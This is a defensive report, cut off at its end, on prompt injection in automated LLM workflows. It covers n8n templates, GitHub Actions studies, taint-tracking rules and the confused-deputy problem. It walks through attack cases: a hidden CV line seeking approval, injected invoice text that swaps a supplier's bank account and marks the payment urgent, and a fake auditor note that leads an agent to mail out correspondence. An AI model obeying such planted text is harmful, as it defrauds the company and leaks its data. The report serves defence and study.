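# Security risks of letting language model output trigger actions in company systems

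## What happens when a model's output triggers an action?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. When it is used as a chatbot, a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Companies now also build these models into automated systems, where a model sorts incoming mail, reads invoices or fills in database fields, and other software acts on the model's output. This saves a good deal of clerical work, but it also gives some influence over the company's software to anyone who can get text to the model. If the model reads email, that may be anyone who knows the address.

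### The parts of a workflow

Firms automated routine office work long before language models existed, and much model-driven automation still follows the older pattern of the workflow, a fixed sequence of automated steps that starts when an event occurs, such as the arrival of an email. On n8n, a platform for building workflows, the user places boxes called nodes on a screen, each standing for one operation, and draws lines between them. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a survey of about 6,000 public n8n workflows, describes four types of node. Triggers start the workflow and supply its first data. Action nodes do something in another service. Core nodes provide general functions, including branching logic that routes data according to its value. AI nodes hold the language model.

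A model step is one in which a language model reads text and produces output. An action step changes something outside the model, for example by sending mail, editing a record or running a command.

n8n's public template *Gmail email classifier with GPT-4 auto-generated draft replies* combines a trigger, model steps, branches and actions in one small workflow. The trigger checks a Gmail account for new messages every 15 minutes. A model step reads each message and assigns it a category such as High Priority, Inquiry or Finance/Billing. The workflow then branches by category, and in each branch another model step drafts a reply using instructions specific to that branch. Urgent mail gets a short reply with clarifying questions, an inquiry gets a fuller answer with next steps, and a billing message gets a structured reply that confirms the amount, due date and invoice number. Action steps then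 add the matching Gmail label to the message and save the reply as a draft in the original thread.

The draft then waits for the mailbox owner, who can correct, send or delete it. Tang and colleagues point out that a workflow that stores a draft preserves human control, while one that sends the mail directly hands the action to the automation. The two workflows could be identical up to that last step. Even the one that stores a draft applies the label without anyone's approval.

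Other templates leave more to the model. Akshay Chug's *Triage Gmail inbox, draft replies, and alert urgent emails* also polls Gmail every 15 minutes and sorts each message into one of five categories. It sends an alert to Slack, the workplace chat service, for urgent messages, archives newsletters and receipts, and moves spam to the trash. It drafts a reply for a person to review only when a message needs one. If the model mislabels a customer's complaint as spam, the mailbox owner may never see it.

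A wrong summary can also mislead a reader, but a reader can check it against knowledge that isn't in the text, such as that this customer never writes in capitals or that the company has no office in the city on the letterhead. A branching step only compares one value with another. If the category field contains "spam", the message goes to the trash, regardless of why the word is there.

A model can have large effects without access to any tools. Tang and colleagues examine an n8n template for processing invoices that staff upload through Slack. Software converts the scanned page to text, and a model then extracts fields such as the vendor and the amount due. Later steps clean up the model's output, check for duplicates, compare the invoice with existing database entries and route it. The model takes no external action itself, but the fields it extracts affect both the routing and the database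 updates. A designer who checks only which tools the model can call will miss these effects.

### Fixed workflows and agents

In the Gmail template, the model chooses among branches that someone defined in advance. Unlike an agent, it cannot add a branch or decide to search the mailbox first. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools itself. A tool is any function the software offers the model, such as "search mail" or "create invoice". Agents usually work in a loop. The model gets a task and a list of tools, calls one, reads the result, and chooses the next call until it judges the task complete.

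Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a widely used guide for developers, makes the same distinction. Workflows run models and tools "through predefined code paths", whereas in agents the models direct their own processes and tool use. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that does the job, with workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. The guide also calls agents ideal for scaling tasks "in trusted environments", which probably doesn't describe a mailbox that accepts messages from strangers.

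Some systems combine the two designs. An n8n workflow can contain an agent as one of its steps, with its own tools attached. The fixed part of the workflow determines what happens before and after the agent runs, but has little control over what the agent does while it runs.

### Prompt injection

A prompt is the text a model receives. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's wishes instead of its operator's. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name a day after Riley Goodside published examples. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to write something else, and the model wrote that. It did the same when a longer prompt warned that the text might contain tricks and told the model to translate it anyway.

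Willison attributed the problem to how developers assembled prompts. They joined their own instruction and the user's text into one string, much as careless programmers had once done with database commands. That older mistake allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

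A language model, unlike a database engine, has no built-in distinction between commands and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. The model receives the instruction to score and the text of the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it only predicts the next token. A line hidden in the CV that asks for approval can therefore work as an instruction.

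Current models do, however, receive labels. Developers wrap each piece of text in markers that identify it as the operator's instructions, the user's request or the output of a tool, and train the model to give some of these more authority than others. The labels help, but they are part of the same sequence as the text they mark. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

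Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied models' internal activity to find out why. They put different labels around the same passages of ordinary web text and trained a simple classifier to recognise from that activity which label was present. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave it text written like a user's request but labelled as tool output. In three of the models they tested, the wording outweighed the label, and the classifier put the probability that this was user text at between 79 and 88%. Attacks also succeeded more often when the measured confusion was higher. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

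If models judge a text's source largely by how it sounds, attackers have good reason to write text that sounds legitimate. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, using deceptive but plausible requests rather than blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions.

Goodside typed the hostile text in himself, but an outsider who wants to attack a company usually has no access to its model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of how such a person can proceed in *Not what you've signed up for*. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where the model will later pick it up, such as a web page, a document or an email. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own applications, which used OpenAI models and mock tools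 for searching the web, reading and sending email, and looking up addresses. These demonstrations of individual attacks show that the method can work but give little indication of how often it does. Greshake and colleagues also named targets that are still relevant: automated spam detection, email clients that send messages by themselves, and data-processing pipelines that run with little oversight.

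*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from its success, since a model may ignore an injection in an email. Prompt injection nevertheless remains unsolved, as Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, said at a conference in June 2026, according to Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. OpenAI, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fogel added that a successful injection can now set off a chain of real actions, where it once produced only a bad answer.

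### The invoice mailbox

A hypothetical company receives its suppliers' invoices at one email address. Each new message triggers a workflow that passes the email and the text of any attachment to a language model. The model's instructions are to extract the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account and the urgency. It returns these as a structured record with one value per field, because the next steps are ordinary software that needs each value in a known place.

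On a normal day a cleaning contractor sends a bill for £1,840, payable within 30 days. The model returns the contractor's name, that amount, the account number printed at the foot of the page, and "normal" for urgency. A logic step finds the contractor in the accounting system. Three action steps follow:

- The workflow forwards the message to the manager who ordered the cleaning.
- It updates the supplier record with the details on the invoice. Suppliers do move offices and change banks, and the company wants its records to keep up.
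- It queues a payment of £1,840 for the next regular payment run. Had the urgency field read "urgent", the payment would have gone into today's.

Each action step reaches its service through a connector, a stored link that includes the login credentials. The company set up the connectors once, and the workflow has used them for every invoice since, so staff don't have to retype account numbers or ask managers for cost codes.

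Commercial products do much the same job. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a feature of its Business Central accounting software that monitors a mailbox, extracts the data from PDF invoices, matches each one to a known vendor and drafts a purchase invoice. This feature has more safeguards than the invented workflow. A human supervisor can check and change the draft, and when the agent creates a new vendor, the software blocks all processing for that vendor until someone lifts the block. Microsoft notes that companies usually approve vendors and their bank accounts by phoning the vendor's finance department. It also advises customers to keep the monitored address internal, so that an employee sees each invoice first and can spot fraud. Some steps that are compulsory in the preview release are due to become optional later.

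Microsoft's product is also an agent in the sense used above. It navigates the accounting software as a human user would and chooses each step based on the context, whereas the invented workflow runs the same steps in the same order for every invoice.

### Error, manipulation and hijacking

The invoice workflow can fail without an attacker. The model may misread a blurred scan and return £18,400 instead of £1,840, or leave out part of the amount, and the next step will write the wrong figure into the database. Innocent model errors like these cost money and annoy suppliers, but ordinary quality control will catch many of them.

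An attacker can place text in an invoice that leads the model to return a value the attacker chose, such as a different bank account, and later steps then act on that value as designed. This is a prompt-to-script path, in which untrusted input, meaning text that an outsider can write or influence, shapes model output that an ordinary step then acts on. Checks designed for innocent errors give limited protection against this. In the invoice template that Tang and colleagues studied, the checks after the model step look mainly for malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous records, and do not fully compare the extracted values with the original invoice. An attacker's account number can pass these checks because it can be complete, correctly formatted and new. Attackers can also target the field that determines where money is sent, whereas innocent errors can occur in almost any field,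 and they can try again with another invoice.

Now suppose the company replaces the fixed sequence with an agent that has tools for searching the mailbox, sending mail, editing supplier records and queueing payments. Injected text can then influence which tools the agent uses as well as what it writes in a field. A hijacked agent might search old correspondence and mail it to a stranger, which is not part of processing invoices. This is a prompt-to-agent path, in which the attacker gets the agent to misuse its own tools. The damage is limited only by the agent's tools and permissions, rather than by the predefined steps of the fixed workflow. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

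The rest of this report covers manipulated outputs and hijacked agents. It leaves out innocent errors, which are a reliability problem, because a company can plan for them in a way it cannot plan for an attacker who adapts.

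## How does an outsider's text turn into an action?

Security engineers used taint tracking to find dangerous paths through software long before those paths included language models. An analysis program marks every value that an outsider can influence, follows the mark through each step that copies or transforms the value, and raises an alarm if it reaches a point where it could do harm. The point where untrusted input enters, such as a web form, is called a source, and the point where data derived from that input causes an effect, such as a database command, is called a sink. The alarm is unnecessary if a step in between makes the value safe or if outsiders can't start the process.

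An alarm means only that a route exists. The analysis can't show whether anyone has used the route, or whether the value passing along it on a given day is false.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to workflows that contain language models. These workflows run on GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss code. In most public projects, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a bug report or request with a title and a body, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. GitHub Actions, the site's workflow service, runs a project's automated steps when either happens. GitHub also calls the reusable building blocks of these workflows "actions", even those that change nothing, so "component" is a less confusing name.

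### A stranger's issue and a script

The main example comes from OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. When someone opens an issue there, a workflow labels it by topic. The first job gives Codex a prompt containing the issue's title and body and an instruction to choose labels and return them as JSON, a common text format for structured data. The second job extracts the labels from Codex's answer and runs a GitHub command that attaches them to the issue.

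The Codex component has a setting that restricts who may start it. This workflow set it to a wildcard, which admits everyone.

The text of a stranger's issue influences the labels that the second job applies with the project's own permissions, even though the stranger can't edit the workflow, see its credentials or run its commands. This is a prompt-to-script path, in which the script receives only the output of a model that processed the stranger's text, not the text itself.

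The same workflow also contains a prompt-to-agent path. Codex is an agent, so the issue text may steer how it uses its tools during the first job, before it returns any labels.

A wrong label is often a minor problem, but some projects use labels as a form of permission. Wang and colleagues list "trusted-label gates" among the protections they found. These gates let a workflow run only after a maintainer (someone who manages the project) has attached a certain label. If a stranger can prompt a model to attach that label, the gate protects very little.

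### Five rules for following the taint

Wang and colleagues built an analyser, TaintAWI, that reads workflow files without running them. It turns each workflow into a graph whose nodes are values and operations, such as an issue's body, a prompt, a model's answer or a shell command. In their notation, τ(v) = ⊤ means that node v is tainted, and u ⇝ v means that data can flow from u to v. *Src* is the set of values an outsider can write. For a component A that calls a model, *Prompt(A)* is the set of inputs the model reads as instructions, and *Output(A)* is the set of results the model writes. Five rules do the rest:

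1. Whatever an outsider can write starts out tainted. u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤
2. Taint spreads wherever the data flows. τ(u) = ⊤ and u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤
3. Tainted text in an agent's prompt is a prompt-to-agent path. τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and A is an agent → report
4. If a model's prompt is tainted, so is its output. τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤
5. Tainted model output that flows to a sink is a prompt-to-script path. τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w and w is a sink → report

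In the labeller, rule 1 marks the issue's title and body as tainted, and rule 2 does the same for the prompt. Codex is an agent, so rule 3 produces a first report. Rule 4 carries the taint to Codex's answer, and rule 2 carries it to the list of labels. Rule 5 produces a second report when the list reaches the command that edits the issue.

Most of this is standard, but Rule 4 is added to make the method work for language models. An analyser can read an ordinary program's code and see which inputs affect which results, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker's text can become hard to trace. A model may paraphrase or translate the text, so that no phrase of it survives. The text may also influence a decision without appearing in the result, or an agent may store it in memory and use it days later in another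 session. The labeller can be influenced without a visible trace, since a label such as "bug" need not contain a single word of the issue that led to it. Rule 4 avoids the problem by treating the whole output as suspect, which deliberately exaggerates the attacker's influence.

This rule causes some false alarms. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes an agent design with the same rule, calls it sound but possibly "overly conservative". In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12 to 14% of the values inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, so the taint was justified for the rest. Their tool inspects how strongly a model draws on each part of its prompt. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed between 44 and 66% of the unnecessary taint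 marks.

The tool judges one recorded call at a time, so it is useful for monitoring a running system but less useful for deciding in advance which routes to close. An attacker may later write in a field that the model ignored in an earlier invoice, so the crude rule is safer for that decision.

After the five rules, TaintAWI checks whether an outsider can start the run. A component may admit only listed users, or the workflow may continue only if the author already works on the project. Wang and colleagues call such checks guards and drop any path that an effective guard blocks. A wildcard list doesn't count as an effective guard. An instruction in the prompt to ignore injection attempts doesn't count either, because the model reads it along with the attack.

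### Both paths through the invoice mailbox

The same rules apply to the hypothetical invoice workflow from the previous section. The source is everything the sender of an email controls: the subject, body, attachment text and display name. All of it goes into the prompt, so under rule 4 all four fields in the record the model outputs are tainted. Each field feeds a step with consequences.

| Field | What the workflow does with it | What a false value changes |
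|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | Looks up the supplier in the accounting system | Whose record the next steps edit |
| Amount | Queues a payment | How much the company pays |
| Bank account | Updates the supplier record | Where the money goes |
| Urgency | Chooses the payment run | How long staff have to notice |

Suppose an attacker knows which contractor cleans the offices and sends a PDF that looks like the contractor's usual bill for £1,840. The file also contains text aimed at the model, which then returns the expected supplier name and amount, but with the attacker's account number and the value "urgent". The logic step finds the contractor because the contractor is real. The workflow forwards the message to the manager, who sees an ordinary cleaning bill. The workflow then overwrites the account number on file and puts the payment into today's run.

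Every component after the model step has worked as designed. Any other payment that takes its account number from the record also goes to the attacker until the contractor's next genuine invoice overwrites the record.

The attacker may not need to fool the model. If a forged bill visibly listed the new account number, the model would extract it correctly and the workflow would act on it. That is ordinary invoice fraud. With prompt injection, the manager can see the contractor's usual account number on the PDF while the accounting system receives a different one. Rule 4 covers both cases because it marks the output as tainted whether or not the model has made a mistake.

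In the agent version of the invoice system, the source is the same email, but rule 3 produces a report as soon as the text reaches the agent's prompt. The attacker is no longer limited to four fields. They might disguise the invoice text as a note from an auditor who needs the past year's correspondence with the supplier. If the agent acts on the note, it calls the search tool, reads the results and calls the mail tool to send them out.

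David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes the model in such a system as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix one by making it check whose request it is serving. David C argues that this fix won't work for a language model, because the model can't reliably identify whose request it is processing.

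### Well-formed but false

All this resembles the injection attacks known from web security, and people who know that field tend to reach for the same remedies, but the resemblance is misleading on one point. SQL injection and shell injection work by breaking out of the place meant for data. GitHub's *Script injections* gives a shell example in which a workflow inserts a pull request's title between quotation marks in a command. A title containing a quotation mark ends the quoted text early, and the shell runs the rest as a command. The attacker has to get the punctuation of a formal language right, and the defender can prevent the attack by passing the title to the command separately, so that the shell never parses it.

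Sending data separately from the command reliably prevents SQL injection, but it would not stop this attack because the false account number contains no SQL commands. It is a number in a field for numbers, so the database would store it without error.

Google's official example workflow for its Gemini command-line tool had a weakness of this sort. The model received a batch of open issues and returned an issue number and labels for each one. A script then applied the labels. The workflow validated the labels but, according to Wang and colleagues, didn't check that the issue number belonged to the batch, so text in one issue could lead to the relabelling of a different issue or pull request. The wrong number would have looked normal because it was a real issue number. Google changed the workflow after their report, but the researchers counted more than 100 other workflows that had adopted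 the example or a close variant.

Some prompt-to-script paths do depend on syntax. GitHub's own collection of templates included a workflow that asked a model to summarise each new issue and then posted the summary as a comment. The workflow pasted the summary into a shell command between single quotes, so a single quote in the summary could end the text early and turn the rest into commands. This was shell injection, but the attacker had to get the model to write the right punctuation. GitHub updated the template in late February 2026 to pass the summary as a variable. Of the 519 workflows that TaintAWI reported, 93 still used the old version. Making the same change in those workflows would stop the shell from running the summary, but it would not change what people read in the comment.

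Parsing and format checks don't detect false values. A parser checks that the model's answer is JSON. A schema, which is a formal description of the permitted structure, is used to check that all four fields are present and that the amount is a number. A format check might count the digits of the account number. The attacker's record passes all of these checks because it has the same form as a legitimate one. Catching it requires information the sender doesn't control, such as the account number already on file or confirmation from a phone call to the contractor.

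Even without an attacker, forcing a model's output into a fixed structure does little to make its content correct. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared models that took orders with and without an enforced JSON schema. With the schema, semantic accuracy, which measures whether the content of the order is right rather than its format, went from 83.0% to 81.3% for the open model gpt-oss-120b and from 31.7% to 36.0% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The schema did reduce the smaller model's unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. The paper recommends that schema-valid output never directly execute a transaction, and that a separate verifier with knowledge of the business check it first. Tighter types, such as a choice from a short fixed list, give an attacker fewer options, but the attacker may still get the model to pick a false value from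 the list, such as "urgent" for a request that isn't.

### OWASP's names for the two halves

OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and many security teams use it to organise their reviews. Two entries in the 2025 edition roughly match the two paths.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers the prompt-to-script half, where model output is insufficiently validated and handled before it reaches other components. OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to additional functions, since whoever influences the prompt influences the output. Most of its examples are of the older kind, in which model output runs in a shell, as script in a browser, or as part of a database query. The remedies are largely to encode output correctly for its destination and use parameterised queries. These remedies would have fixed GitHub's summary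 template. Only the more general advice, to treat the model like any other user and validate its responses, helps with the false account number.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers the prompt-to-agent half. It describes a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, and attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In one scenario, similar to the invoice agent, a personal assistant needs to read a mailbox to summarise new messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send mail. A malicious email then causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A read-only plugin, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message would have prevented this.

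The match is loose because OWASP's definition of excessive agency doesn't require an agent that chooses its own tools. The fixed invoice workflow, which pays bills without asking anyone, arguably has excessive autonomy too. Government advice from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre groups uses of model output differently and may be easier to apply. It lists drafting text for human review as a safer use, and lists uses as higher-risk if the output automatically executes something, changes a system, queries a database or sends a message outside the organisation. Both versions of the invoice system are in the higher-risk group.

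OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. Prompt injection is still first, excessive agency is now third, and improper output handling is tenth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A company that works down the list would therefore reach the prompt-to-script half last, even though that half was much larger, at least on GitHub.

### How often the paths occur on GitHub

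Wang and colleagues first collected 1,033 candidate components with readable descriptions, mainly from the AI section of GitHub's marketplace, and used a language model to extract the properties that matter for taint tracking. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 and agreed with 95.9% of the extracted entries. They also reviewed the most widely used components in full by hand. Of the 1,033 candidates, 160 were agents, 572 called a model without giving it tools, and the rest did not use a language model. Only 21 let a project restrict who could start them.

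They then searched for workflows that use these components and found 13,392, in 10,792 repositories. TaintAWI found a tainted path in 881 of them. An effective guard blocked the path in 362 of those (41%), which left 519 reports. The researchers manually reviewed all 519 and found that 496 were exploitable and 23 were false alarms. Of the exploitable cases, 343 were new. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, but nobody had fixed them.

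| Confirmed cases | Number | Share of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-script path | 419 | 84.5% |
| Prompt-to-agent path | 103 | 20.8% |
| Both paths (included in each row above) | 26 | 5.2% |
| Untrusted text came from an issue's title or body | 429 | 86.5% |
| Path ended in a change on GitHub, such as a label or comment | 391 | 78.8% |
| Path ended in a shell or tool call | 307 | 61.9% |

In 393 cases (79.2%), the component was ai-inference, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text. It has no tools, so a review of the model's tools alone would have passed all of these workflows.

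About half of the 795 workflows in the study that use ai-inference were exploitable. Anthropic's Claude Code component accounts for only 13 confirmed cases, though it is a full agent and by far the most popular component in the study, with 5,212 workflows. Part of the difference surely comes from the copying of GitHub's summary template. Another part is that the Claude Code component has settings to keep outsiders from starting it, while ai-inference has none. Protection from outsiders usually came from the component itself, which supplied an effective guard in 335 of the 362 protected workflows. Workflow authors had added one in only 56 (29 had both).

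These guards limit who may start a run, but they don't make the model's output more trustworthy. A company also can't apply them in the same way to a mailbox meant to receive invoices from outside.

Wang and colleagues also ran four other scanners on the same workflows. Two look for unsafe prompts in workflow files, and two are general taint analysers for GitHub, which the researchers gave a list of the prompts that count as sinks. Each scanner raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts but found at most 78 of the 496 confirmed cases and none of the 419 prompt-to-script cases. The researchers didn't give the general analysers rule 4, reasoning that this would build the core of their own tool into its competitors. Without that rule, the taint stops at the prompt. TaintAWI itself finds no prompt-to-script cases when they switch the rule off, and its total falls from 496 to 103. The comparison therefore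 shows how much detection depends on the rule, and that a company running these scanners as supplied would have missed prompt-to-script paths, but it doesn't rank the scanners in general.

The count of 496 also includes only cases that TaintAWI found. To estimate what it missed, the researchers sampled 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised and found 13 real cases. It is unknown how many paths all five tools missed, so 496 is best read as a lower bound for these workflows at that time. The number of workflows has since grown. In September 2026, a GitHub search reported in *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code component. The two searches counted somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

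In these figures, "exploitable" means that reviewers judged that an attacker could reach the sink if they could open issues, submit pull requests or post comments, but couldn't change workflow files or read secrets. The reviewers did not measure how often a model would follow the attacker's instructions. The researchers formally reported 85 of the new cases to project maintainers, who had sent 26 replies and accepted or fixed 24 cases at the time of writing. Attackers have used such a path at least once, in the Cline incident, where an issue's text was the first step towards an unauthorised software release.

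All the data come from GitHub, which is unusual because its workflows are public files that a program can read by the thousand and its public projects invite text from strangers. A company's mail and accounting workflows are private, and no comparable count of them exists. The five rules apply to such systems with little change, but the percentages may differ.

Isbarov and colleagues add to the static analysis by running real attacks on live GitHub workflows in throwaway repositories, using nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the hostile text was in an issue or a pull request description, six of the nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted every attack in the comparison. Both attacks tried on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, succeeded. A tainted path therefore doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, and some of the 496 workflows would probably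 have resisted these particular attacks with a newer model.

It is debatable how reassuring this is. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and by their own calculation an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. Their attacks also had conspicuous goals, such as stealing credentials or getting a reviewer to approve bad code. They didn't test requests for a slightly wrong label or a different account number, which a model may be less likely to recognize as attacks. When the same kind of text was in a file that the agent's software loads as the project's own instructions, both attacks tested this way succeeded against seven of the nine models. An outsider could add such a file through a pull request.

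## How many workflows act unchecked, and whose permissions do they use?

Companies rarely publish the workflows that handle their mail and accounts, but many people publish workflow templates for others to copy. Tang and colleagues took 6,003 templates that include a language model from n8n's public library. They checked how often the model's output can reach an action in another service, and whether a person has to approve that action first.

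### From the model to the action

n8n saves each workflow as a file that lists its nodes, their settings and the connections between them. The researchers' program reads the file and marks which nodes are language models, external actions, control or validation steps, and human approval steps. It then starts at each model node, follows the connections forward for up to six steps, and labels every path that reaches an external action. A model connected straight to Slack has a direct path. If a branch or a parser comes in between, the path runs through workflow logic, and if an approval step does, the path is human-mediated.

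Each workflow gets one label, even if it has several paths. It is human-gated if any path includes human approval, logic-gated if no path does but at least one goes through workflow logic, and direct if it acts without either.

| What the program found | Workflows | Share of 6,003 |
|---|---|---|
| Action through workflow logic | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct action | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path from the model to an action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
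| No model node it could trace from | 372 | 6.20% |
| Human approval before an action | 167 | 2.78% |

The last figure makes approval look slightly rarer than it is, because it includes workflows that take no action and so have nothing to approve. The program traced a path from model to action in 4,268 workflows. It found an approval step in 167 of those, about 4%, and none in the other 4,101.

The 4% could be too high or too low. One approval step labels the whole workflow as requiring approval, so the figure includes a template that asks before publishing a post but updates a customer record without asking. The program also counted only approval nodes and explicit phrases such as "wait for approval", so it may have missed some improvised gates. It ignored words such as "review" and "confirm" because they often describe the task rather than a safeguard. A workflow that saves a reply as a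 Gmail draft probably counts as acting without approval, although a person still has to press "send".

The 4,268 workflows are also not all open to attack. An "external action" can be an email to a customer or a note in the owner's own spreadsheet. More importantly, the study traces the model's output to an action but doesn't examine who can write the text the model reads. Some of these workflows surely process only text that their owner typed in.

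It may also miss some dangerous workflows, because six steps is a short distance in a large workflow and n8n connects an agent's tools outside the ordinary execution path. An agent that sends mail with its own tool and then stops could appear to have no path to an action. The figures are best read as a count of possible prompt-to-script paths.

### What "workflow logic" checks

The largest group of workflows is labeled "logic-gated", but the program assigns that label by node type, regardless of what the node checks, so it can suggest more protection than a workflow has. A branch that sends urgent messages to one Slack channel and the rest to another qualifies, as does a parser that turns the model's text into JSON. Some nodes in this category do screen content, such as n8n's guardrail node, but the study doesn't count them separately.

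The templates' error handling has a similar limitation. Tang and colleagues found built-in error handling in 1,829 workflows and could link it to a model's output in 684. Most settings make the workflow continue after an error, retry the step, or pass something on even when a step returns nothing. Nodes designed to stop the workflow account for about 2% of the 5,383 instances. All these mechanisms respond to failed steps, so they wouldn't catch a well-formed but false account number, which doesn't make any step fail.

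The Slack invoice template described earlier, which the researchers used as a case study, has much more logic than that. According to Han's *Automated invoice payment tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB*, it searches a database for the invoice, mainly by invoice number and optionally by currency and vendor. It compares the new document with the existing entry and selects the next action from a fixed list, such as creating an unpaid invoice, recording a partial payment or marking an invoice as paid in full. A currency mismatch, an overpayment or an ambiguous match goes to manual review. The workflow then posts a message in Slack and waits until someone approves the invoice as paid, approves it as unpaid or archives it.

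These are sensible bookkeeping checks, and they would catch many misread scans. They are weaker against manipulation because the workflow searches for the matching database entry using values the model extracted, so anyone who influences those values also influences which entry is used for the comparison. A forged receipt with a genuine invoice number, the right currency and a plausible amount would likely pass.

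Even when a case reaches a reviewer, the Slack message shows the amount paid so far, the amount on this receipt and the new total, with buttons for a one-click decision. A reviewer who doesn't open the original document is deciding based on the model's figures.

In the other case study, a person reviews every action before it happens. In Sarvia's *Production AI Playbook* template, someone submits a text through a form, a model improves it, and the workflow sends the result to a reviewer in Slack or Gmail. If the reviewer approves the text, the workflow publishes it, and if not, the workflow follows a separate branch. If nobody answers within the time limit, the request goes to a manager. That last branch is easy to forget, and according to n8n's guide to human oversight, a workflow continues without approval data when its waiting time runs out. The outcome then depends on how the next step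 handles the missing answer.

Here the reviewer sees the same text that readers will see, which makes the decision easier than approving three numbers taken from a PDF, though this doesn't establish how well reviewers catch attacks in practice. n8n's guide also suggests that if a reviewer approves 99% of a workflow's outputs, the company can consider replacing approval with occasional spot checks. That is reasonable for ordinary model errors but poor advice for attacks, which may be far rarer than one in a hundred and still do more damage than all the errors together.

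This evidence shows only how the workflows were designed. Public templates are often tutorials or demonstrations, and a company may add or remove an approval step before using one. The files contain no credentials, model outputs or run records, so they can't show whether an attack would succeed. *Comment and Control* (2026) tested public n8n workflows in isolated systems with mock credentials and confirmed that some were vulnerable. This shows that the problem extends beyond GitHub, but not what share of the 4,268 workflows an attacker could exploit.

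### A program that serves two masters

A stranger who emails an invoice has no login for the company's accounting system, so they can't change a supplier's bank details directly. The system accepts the same change from the workflow, because the workflow has permission to make it.

This makes the workflow a confused deputy. Hardy tells the "nearly true story" behind the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). About eleven years earlier, a company called Tymshare rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory so it could save them.

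The billing records were also in that directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds no obvious culprit in the code. The part that wrote debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong only when the engineers added the extra permission. Checking for the name of the billing file wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. Blocking the whole directory would have stopped people who had legitimate access to it. The underlying problem was that the compiler, which in Hardy's words "serves two masters", had authority from both the customer who ran it and the engineers who installed it. When it opened a file, it had no way to tell the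 operating system which of them it was acting for.

Hardy's solution was to have customers give the compiler a *capability* instead of a file name. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, so they could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the same problem in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and

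(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee doesn't have permission to open the personnel database, but the agent does, and it provides the salaries.

Running the query with the employee's own permissions could prevent this, because the database would reject the query. The invoice mailbox is harder to secure this way because the sender of an email isn't a user of the accounting system and has no permissions there. If the workflow could do only what the sender is allowed to do, it couldn't process even a genuine invoice. It has to use someone else's permissions, and the company decides whose when it sets up the connectors.

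### Whose login a run uses

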